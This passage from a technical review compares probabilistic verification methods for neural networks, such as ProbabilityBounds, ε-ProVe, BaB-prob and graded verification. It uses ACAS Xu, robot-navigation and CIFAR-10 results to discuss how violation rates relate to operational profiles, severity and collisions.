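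ε-ProVe's published bounds can't rank networks, because they limit the rate only from above. Ordering the networks by their upper bounds gives wrong answers. N5,9 has a lower upper bound than N5,2, at 2.87% against 3.41%, but in the million-input samples its violation rate is twice as high, at 2.17% against 1.08%. The bounds also vary from run to run: three published figures for N5,8 are 3.38%, 4.52% and 4.85%. Marzari and colleagues note that the method works equally well for listing unsafe boxes. That would add a lower bound, and two networks could then have intervals that don't overlap.

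### ProbabilityBounds

Boetius and colleagues compute bounds that are certain to hold. Their algorithm, ProbabilityBounds, is a form of branch and bound that tries to prove each box of inputs entirely safe or entirely unsafe by bounding the network's output, as ProVe_SLR does. Each box proved safe lowers the upper bound on the violation rate by the size of the box, and each box proved unsafe raises the lower bound by its size. The algorithm splits the undecided boxes, starting with the largest.

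The true rate always lies between the two bounds, which differ by the total size of the undecided boxes. A user of ProbabilityBounds can stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough, whereas an exact counter must decide every box. Boetius and colleagues ran ProbabilityBounds on a desktop computer with a ten-year-old processor and no graphics card.

| Network | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
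|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.03% to 0.51% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 0.96% to 1.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.90% to 2.66% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

After ten minutes, N4,9 is clearly the best of the three, while the intervals for N4,3 and N5,8 still overlap between 1.90% and 1.92%. After an hour, none of the intervals overlap, which proves that N4,9 violates φ2 least often and N5,8 most often. Exact counting gave the same ranking but took more than four times as long, even on faster hardware.

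The interval narrows more slowly as the undecided boxes shrink towards the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Running for an hour instead of ten seconds, 360 times as long, made N4,3's interval about 4.4 times narrower. With random sampling, 360 times as many samples make an interval about 19 times narrower.

Boetius and colleagues also give bounds on the violation rate for all 36 networks after one minute. These bounds determine which network has the higher rate in 52 of the 630 pairs. Forty of those pairs involve N3,2, N3,3, N4,2 or N5,3, which have few violations or none. The other 12 are among the 496 pairs in which both networks are clear violators. A longer run would rank more pairs, as the three networks in the table show.

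Two other ACAS Xu properties were much harder. After an hour, the violation rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 30.45% for N1,9 on φ7, and from 0% to 15.23% for N2,9 on φ8. Because both lower bounds are 0%, these results don't show whether any violation exists.

### How many pairs each method settles

The comparison below covers the 32 networks that clearly violate φ2. The times come from different computers, so only the large differences mean much.

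| Method | Guarantee | Time per network | Pairs settled, out of 496 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, a million inputs | interval, 99% confidence for all 32 together | 0.5 s | about 360 (Hoeffding) or 460 (binomial) |
| CountingProVe | interval, 99% confidence for each network | about 4 h | 0 |
| ε-ProVe | upper bound, 99.9% confidence | 4 to 28 s | 0 |
| ProbabilityBounds | certain interval | 1 min | 12 |

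Plain sampling ranks these networks best by a wide margin. The developer can choose the confidence level, which weakens the argument by Boetius and colleagues that guaranteed bounds are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. A million samples can place a rate within 0.35 percentage points with a chance of error below one in a billion. The guarantee from ProbabilityBounds is also limited in practice, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors to later work.

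Guaranteed bounds are more useful when violations are very rare. If ProbabilityBounds finds one tiny box where every input is a violation, it proves that the rate is above 0, and if it shows that every box is safe, it proves that the rate is exactly 0. It can therefore distinguish a perfect network from a nearly perfect one, which sampling can do only if it hits a violation. But a verifier's safe-or-unsafe verdict also distinguishes these two networks.

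### Newer methods and larger inputs

Cutting the region into boxes becomes slow as the number of inputs grows. Boetius and colleagues reached this limit on income-prediction networks with up to eight variables. Most of the variables are categorical, such as marital status, and the network has a separate 0-or-1 input for each possible value. Their program settled a fairness question for seven variables (67 inputs) in about 22 minutes, but failed to finish within an hour for eight variables (68 inputs). The problem is smaller than the number of inputs suggests, because only one of the inputs for each categorical variable can be 1 at a time.

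Choosing better cuts can save work. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fits a regression tree to them. The tree divides the region into boxes using a series of simple thresholds, which tend to follow the boundary. The program then checks each box with guaranteed output limits, so random samples affect where it cuts but not whether the bounds are correct. The method is for inputs with normally distributed noise instead of a uniform distribution. Li and colleagues report that it is up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound on benchmarks including ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller.

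In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) split ReLU units into "on" and "off" cases instead of splitting the input region. In ordinary verification, this works better for networks with many inputs, because the number of splits depends on the undecided units rather than directly on the number of input dimensions. They tested the method on models for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier methods on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs.

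The drawback is that each case is now the set of inputs that satisfy several linear inequalities, rather than a box, and computing the exact size of such a set can itself be #P-hard. Boetius and colleagues gave this as the reason splitting on units is difficult for probabilities. Wang and Tsiotras suggest numerical integration or random sampling for general input distributions. If the sizes are estimated by sampling, the final bounds are no longer certain.

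BaB-prob gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the output is acceptable with at least a given probability. Its answers for two networks can still rank them if the threshold falls between their rates. For example, at least 98% of the region of φ2 is safe for N4,3, but less than 98% is safe for N5,8. A quick random sample of inputs to each network would show that 98% is a good threshold to try, and a method with guaranteed bounds could then prove the order.

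For users who want a map of the region as well as a rate, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents RF-ProVe, which builds boxes using a method modelled on random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees. It gives probabilistic guarantees on how few wrong inputs the boxes contain and how much of the target region they cover. Like ε-ProVe, it gives up certainty to handle networks too large for exact methods.

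## What the violation rate leaves out

The violation rate gives every input the same weight, but a system in use receives some inputs far more often than others. Suppose network A violates a property on exactly 1% of the region and network B on exactly 10%. If half of the inputs the system receives fall in the 1% where A fails, and only 2% fall in the 10% where B fails, then A fails 25 times as often as B despite its lower violation rate.

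### Equal weights depend on the coordinates

Equal weights depend on how the developer describes an input, which weakens the case for them as the neutral choice when nobody knows how the system will be used. Suppose an intruder aircraft can be anywhere up to some maximum distance. Network A fails when the intruder is within the nearest tenth of that distance, and network B fails when it is in the farthest twentieth. If the developer describes the position by distance and direction, as ACAS Xu does, the violation rate is 10% for A and 5% for B. If the developer marks the position on a map, the rates are shares of a circle's area, which are 0.1² = 1% for A and 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% for B. A therefore ranks worse than B under the first description and better under the second.

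If one network's violation rate is far enough above another's, it will also fail more often in use, even when some inputs are more common than others. Suppose every part of the region comes up between 1/K and K times as often as its size suggests. A network with violation rate r then fails in use with a probability between r/K and Kr, so the order of two networks is certain if one rate is more than K² times the other. On φ2, the rates of N4,9 and N5,8 differ by a factor of nearly 15, so their order holds for any K up to 3.8. The rates of N4,3 and N5,8 differ by a factor of only 1.54, so their order could reverse if some inputs were 25% more common than their share of the region and others 20% less common.

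### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

The violation rate weights all inputs equally, which amounts to assuming a uniform distribution. Developers can instead use a probability distribution that describes the inputs the system will receive. This idea predates #DNN-Verification. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) proposed measuring the probability of a violation under a model of the inputs. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) called for a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε, on the grounds that real inputs come from distributions no adversary has chosen. That reasoning doesn't apply to a system under attack.

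ProbabilityBounds, the branch-and-bound method for bounding the rate, needs no new search for this. Whenever it settles a box of inputs, it counts the probability that an input falls in the box, which under a uniform distribution is the box's size. It splits the most probable boxes first, as Li and colleagues also do, so it concentrates on the most common situations.

The main requirement is a formula for the probability of a box. For independent inputs, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual ranges. If the first input falls in the box's range 30% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the box has a probability of 6%. Boetius and colleagues also allow Bayesian networks, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the values of a few others, and they fitted one to US census data for their income-prediction networks. Correlated normal distributions have no such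 formula, but the developer can add a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent normal inputs into correlated ones.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so a tester can randomly sample inputs as they occur in use and get the same guarantee from the same number of samples. This doesn't require a formula for the distribution. Records of real operation would be enough, provided the recorded situations are independent of each other. Readings taken a second apart on the same flight are not independent.

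The weights can raise or lower the estimated failure rate. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tested this on a classifier of points in a square. They cut the square into 250 × 250 cells, estimated the error rate λᵢ in each cell and the share Opᵢ of use that falls there, and computed

failure probability = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ.

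The violation rate was 0.298% with equal weights and 0.489%, or 64% higher, with the estimated weights. The classifier's errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square, where most of the data also lie. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the weighted estimate was much lower than the unweighted one.

### What it costs to know the distribution

The operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs a network receives in use, is often harder to obtain than the violation rate. Dong and colleagues point out that training data is a poor guide to it, because developers usually balance the data so that the network performs well on every category. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of stop signs and speed limit signs gives little information about how often a car encounters each. The profile may also be uncertain during training and change later.

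The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 250 steps per input, five inputs already give nearly a trillion cells, almost all of which would contain no data. For an underwater inspection vehicle whose camera images each contain 196,608 values, Dong and colleagues trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, and estimated the profile from those. The result then depends on whether the compression keeps the relevant information. Dong and colleagues suggest filling gaps with records from similar products, expert knowledge and simulation, and updating the profile while the system runs. Self-driving cars are easier to profile because companies have recorded millions of miles of driving.

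If the estimated profile assigns 1% of use to the wrong inputs, the failure probability can be wrong by up to one percentage point, which is more than the gap between N4,3 and N5,8. The bounds from ProbabilityBounds don't account for this error, because they are guaranteed only for the distribution the user supplies.

For a controller, the profile also depends on the network. A robot that turns early meets fewer obstacles at close range than one that turns late, so two controllers in the same building have different profiles. Records made with the old controller may therefore mislead a developer considering a new one.

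### Grading wrong outputs

The violation rate also treats all violations as equally bad. Suppose two road-sign classifiers each misread 1% of the altered images of a stop sign. The first mistakes them for yield signs, and the second for 50 mph speed limit signs. The second classifier is clearly more dangerous, even though both have the same violation rate.

*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) proposes a way to check for such differences, called Abstract DNN-Verification. The analyst defines nested groups of outputs, starting with the fully correct ones and widening to include ones that are wrong but tolerable. The verifier then looks for the strictest group that contains every output the network can give in the region.

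In their road-sign example, the verifier bounds the score of each sign over all allowed changes to an image. The score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3, and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The network picks the sign with the highest score, and because the ranges overlap, the bounds don't determine which it will pick. A complete verifier would normally have to split the problem further, but it can stop if the analyst has put both signs in a group of safety-critical signs. The network can't pick "speed limit", so the verdict is "abstract safe", meaning that any error stays within the tolerable group.

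To find the possible answers, the verifier discards every output whose upper bound is no higher than another output's lower bound. Marzari and colleagues show this on a small network with five outputs. Outputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe, output 1 is tolerable and output 4 is unsafe. For the original region, only outputs 2 and 5 remain, so the network is safe. When they widen the range of the third input from 0.8–1 to 0–1, output 1 can no longer be discarded, but output 4 still can, because it is at most −0.5 and output 2 is at least 3.5. The network is therefore still abstract safe. A search of the widened region confirmed that the network chooses output 1 in a small part of it.

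### Why grading stays NP-complete

Ordinary verification is a special case of the new problem, with the correct outputs as the only group, so the new problem is at least as hard. To show that the problem is also in NP, Marzari and colleagues use the computed output ranges as the evidence. This argument has a gap, because the ranges can be too wide to determine the answer. If they always determined it, the problem would be solvable in polynomial time, since a computer can work out the ranges that quickly without any hint.

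The activation patterns that Sälzer and Lange used for ordinary verification can also be used to show that deciding whether a network ever gives an output outside a tolerable group is in NP. If it does, then for some input a forbidden output is at least as high as all the others. This condition is a set of linear inequalities, so a linear program can confirm it for a guessed activation pattern. Since the problem is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

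A coarser group can be easier to check because the bounds have to rule out fewer outputs. Existing verifiers can handle each group as an ordinary property. A hierarchy is therefore another way to add up several verdicts, except that its properties are ordered by strictness.

### The Habitat and CIFAR-10 experiments

Marzari and colleagues first tested a robot in Habitat, a 3D simulator, where it has to follow a simulated person without bumping into them. For each of three situations, they set strict limits on the robot's speed and turning for "safe" and looser ones for "abstract safe". When the person walks towards the robot, for example, backing away quickly in a straight line is safe, and backing away slowly while turning is abstract safe. They then altered the camera images in three ways: adding a bright patch of 16 × 16 pixels, making small changes to the whole image, and simulating a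 sensor fault that blacks out each pixel in a 32 × 32 patch with 30% probability.

| Situation | Bright patch | Small changes everywhere | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approaches | abstract safe | abstract safe | unsafe |
| Person moves away | safe | abstract safe | abstract safe |
| Person approaches from behind | safe | safe | safe |

With only the strict limits, the verdict would be "violated" in five of the nine cases. Grading shows that four of these are mild and that the sensor fault is the most serious. The grades rank the attacks on a single trained robot. They could also rank several robots under one attack, but the experiment doesn't test that.

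The second experiment used 50 verification questions about CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The strictest of its three levels requires the exact class, the middle level allows confusion within groups such as mammals or land vehicles, and the loosest requires only that the network distinguish animals from vehicles.

| ε | Level | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
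| 1/255 | exact class | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | small groups | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | animal or vehicle | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | exact class | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | small groups | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

Looser groups can only reduce the number of failures, but the size of the reduction is informative. About half of all possible mix-ups between two classes are between two animals or two vehicles, yet at 2/255 the verifier found an image that crosses from one group to the other in only one case. The number of timeouts also fell from 12 to 4.

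A developer can combine severity with frequency by running a counting or sampling method once for each level of severity. The developer might find that one network gives the wrong class on 3% of the region and a dangerous one on 0.1%, while another gives the wrong class on 1% and a dangerous one on 0.5%.

### Who chooses the groups

One objection is that the analyst decides which errors are tolerable, so a generous analyst can make a poor network look good. Marzari and colleagues accept that the hierarchy reflects the analyst's judgement. They reply that every safety property does, and that researchers in the field accept this as long as the choice is based on knowledge of the application.

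The reply is right about ordinary properties, since someone had to decide, for example, how strict φ2 should be. But a hierarchy adds more such choices, and they can be hard to defend. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, horses belong to both the mammals and the land vehicles, so mistaking a car for a horse counts as a tolerable error, while mistaking it for a cat does not. Mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign may be tolerable or not, depending on how the rest of the car responds. Marzari and colleagues suggest that the car could slow down and stop at either sign, which would make the error harmless, but in a car without that rule it could cause a crash.

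Developers comparing networks can limit the problem by fixing the groups before they see any results and reporting every level. If one network does better at all levels, the exact choice of groups matters less.

### One wrong output and a crash

A property such as φ2 concerns a single output, but a controller produces a new one at least once a second. The consequences of a violation depend on how much time is left to correct it.

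In the ACAS Xu networks, the danger of a wrong advisory can depend heavily on when it is given. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, model a strong turn as 3 degrees per second and define a near collision as two aircraft at the same altitude coming within 500 feet of each other. Suppose an aircraft flies at 500 feet per second and an intruder comes straight at it. A strong turn takes just over six seconds to move the aircraft 500 feet sideways. If the network wrongly advises "clear of conflict" for one second when the two are 20 seconds from meeting, the aircraft still has 19 seconds to turn. The same mistake at six and a half seconds makes a near collision unavoidable. The violation rate counts each of these mistakes as one violation.

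A network can also satisfy its properties and still be part of an unsafe system. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports that φ3 and φ4 fail on only three of the 45 networks. Yet Bak and Tran found collisions in the complete system, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They worked backwards from every possible near collision, computing which states could have led to it one second earlier and running the networks to check whether they would have given the necessary advice. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

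To keep the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. As the rounding gets finer, their method eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one. Unlike ordinary verification, it needs a model of how the aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that any guarantee of safety must include such a model. It also describes work that uses the model to derive properties of single outputs that together rule out collisions. A network that satisfies all of these properties is safe in the loop, but if it violates some of them, its violation rate still doesn't measure how often the aircraft would collide.

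### Violation rates and collisions in simulation

Corsi and colleagues compared violation rates with collisions in two navigation tasks. In the first, an agent moves across a grid and must not step into a cell that contains an obstacle. They tested 25 networks for about 120,000 steps each, and none ever collided, yet the reported violation rates for this task are between 0.05% and 0.09%. Even at the lower rate, 120,000 inputs drawn evenly from the region would include about 60 violations. Not every step took place next to an obstacle, but the absence of collisions suggests that the agents rarely reach the states where they fail.

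In the second task, which is closer to real use, a wheeled robot steers towards a target using 15 laser distance readings. Corsi and colleagues trained networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3, and measured how often each robot collided, first from ordinary starting points and then from points near its own violations.

| Algorithm | Violation rate | Collisions, ordinary starts | Collisions, starts near violations |
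|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.8% | 1% ± 0.9 | 19% ± 2.4 |
| PPO | 1.4% | 2% ± 1.1 | 23% ± 4.3 |
| PPO | 1.9% | 1% ± 0.7 | 17% ± 2.5 |
| PPO | 2.1% | 1% ± 0.4 | 20% ± 3.5 |
| PPO | 2.8% | 2% ± 1.3 | 21% ± 3.4 |
| TD3 | 1.0% | 1% ± 0.4 | 12% ± 1.3 |
| TD3 | 2.1% | 1% ± 0.3 | 19% ± 2.1 |
| TD3 | 4.5% | 1% ± 0.6 | 26% ± 2.2 |
| TD3 | 6.5% | 2% ± 1.5 | 34% ± 2.4 |

Violations are dangerous, since robots that start near their own violations collide about ten times as often or more. The starting points alone don't explain this, because when Corsi and colleagues placed four of the PPO robots near the fifth robot's violations, those four collided only 1% to 3% of the time.

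It is less clear whether the violation rate ranks the robots correctly. For TD3, the order by violation rate exactly matches the order by collisions near violations. The two orders differ for PPO, where the robot with a rate of 1.4% has the most such collisions and the one with 1.9% has the fewest. The PPO rates are closer together, and the differences in collisions are not much larger than the margins of error, so this is weak evidence in either direction. The last column also doesn't show how often a robot gets near its violations.

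Collisions from ordinary starts would be the best test, but the collision rates all lie between 1% and 2%, with margins of error about as wide as the differences between them. Telling 1% from 2% reliably would take a few thousand runs per robot. A comparison of network sizes is a further hint that the two measures can diverge. The average violation rate on this task rose from 1.69% for the smallest networks to 4.59% for the largest, although Corsi and colleagues had kept only networks that performed about equally well in ordinary tests. The properties also don't cover every way the robot can collide, so some crashes may involve no violation.

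When a robot runs in a simulator, developers can measure collisions directly, so the violation rate is most useful for finding dangerous states that ordinary runs miss.

### When each network is better at something

Most systems must satisfy more than one property, and the best network on one may not be the best on another. For example, one property might forbid flying on towards a nearby intruder, while another forbids unnecessary turns.

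| Network | Violation rate, property 1 | Violation rate, property 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 1% |

If both properties count equally, the totals are 6 for A and 3 for B, so B is better. If a violation of property 1 counts w times as much as a violation of property 2, the totals are w + 5 for A and 2w + 1 for B, so A is better when w is more than 4. A verifier can compute all four rates, but it can't determine what w should be.

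Two networks can be ranked without weighting the properties when one is at least as good as the other on every property, but this becomes rare as properties are added. If rankings on different properties were unrelated, one network would beat the other on both of two properties half the time, and on all ten ACAS Xu properties about once in 500 comparisons. Real rankings are probably related, since a badly trained network tends to do badly on many properties, so one network should win on every property more often than this.

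The rates can't be added directly because each is a share of a different region. A one percent violation rate means far more failures in a region that the system enters every minute than in one it enters once a year. To make the rates comparable, a developer has to multiply each one by how often the system enters the region, which comes from the operational profile, and by the harm a violation causes, which is a judgement about severity.

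The verifier built by Boetius and colleagues allows such a formula. It accepts several probabilities and a function that combines them, and proves whether the result is at least 0. They use it for fairness, where the function compares how often a network's output is yes for two groups of people, commonly requiring one rate to be at least 80% of the other. A developer could enter a weighted sum of violation rates in the same way, but would still have to choose the weights. By treating A and B as one large network with two sets of outputs, the developer could even seek a proof that A's sum is lower.

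Safety engineers derive some of the weights from fault trees, which trace how component failures combine into an accident. Suppose the underwater vehicle gets too close to a pipeline only if its classifier misreads an image and its acoustic guidance fails. If these failures are independent and have probabilities of 1% and 5%, the probability of the accident is 0.05%. A fault tree can show how much each kind of error contributes to the same accident, but not whether a damaged pipeline is worse than a missed inspection. Dong and colleagues note that the people involved would disagree about which is worse. The pipeline's owner cares most about the pipeline, the inspection company also cares about its vehicle and its service, and a regulator cares about the environment.

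A developer can avoid choosing numerical weights by ranking networks on the most serious property first and using the others only to break ties. But this in effect gives that property unlimited weight. A network that flies on towards an intruder in 1.00% of the region would rank above one that does so in 1.01%, even if the first made unnecessary turns in 90% of the other region and the second in only 1%.
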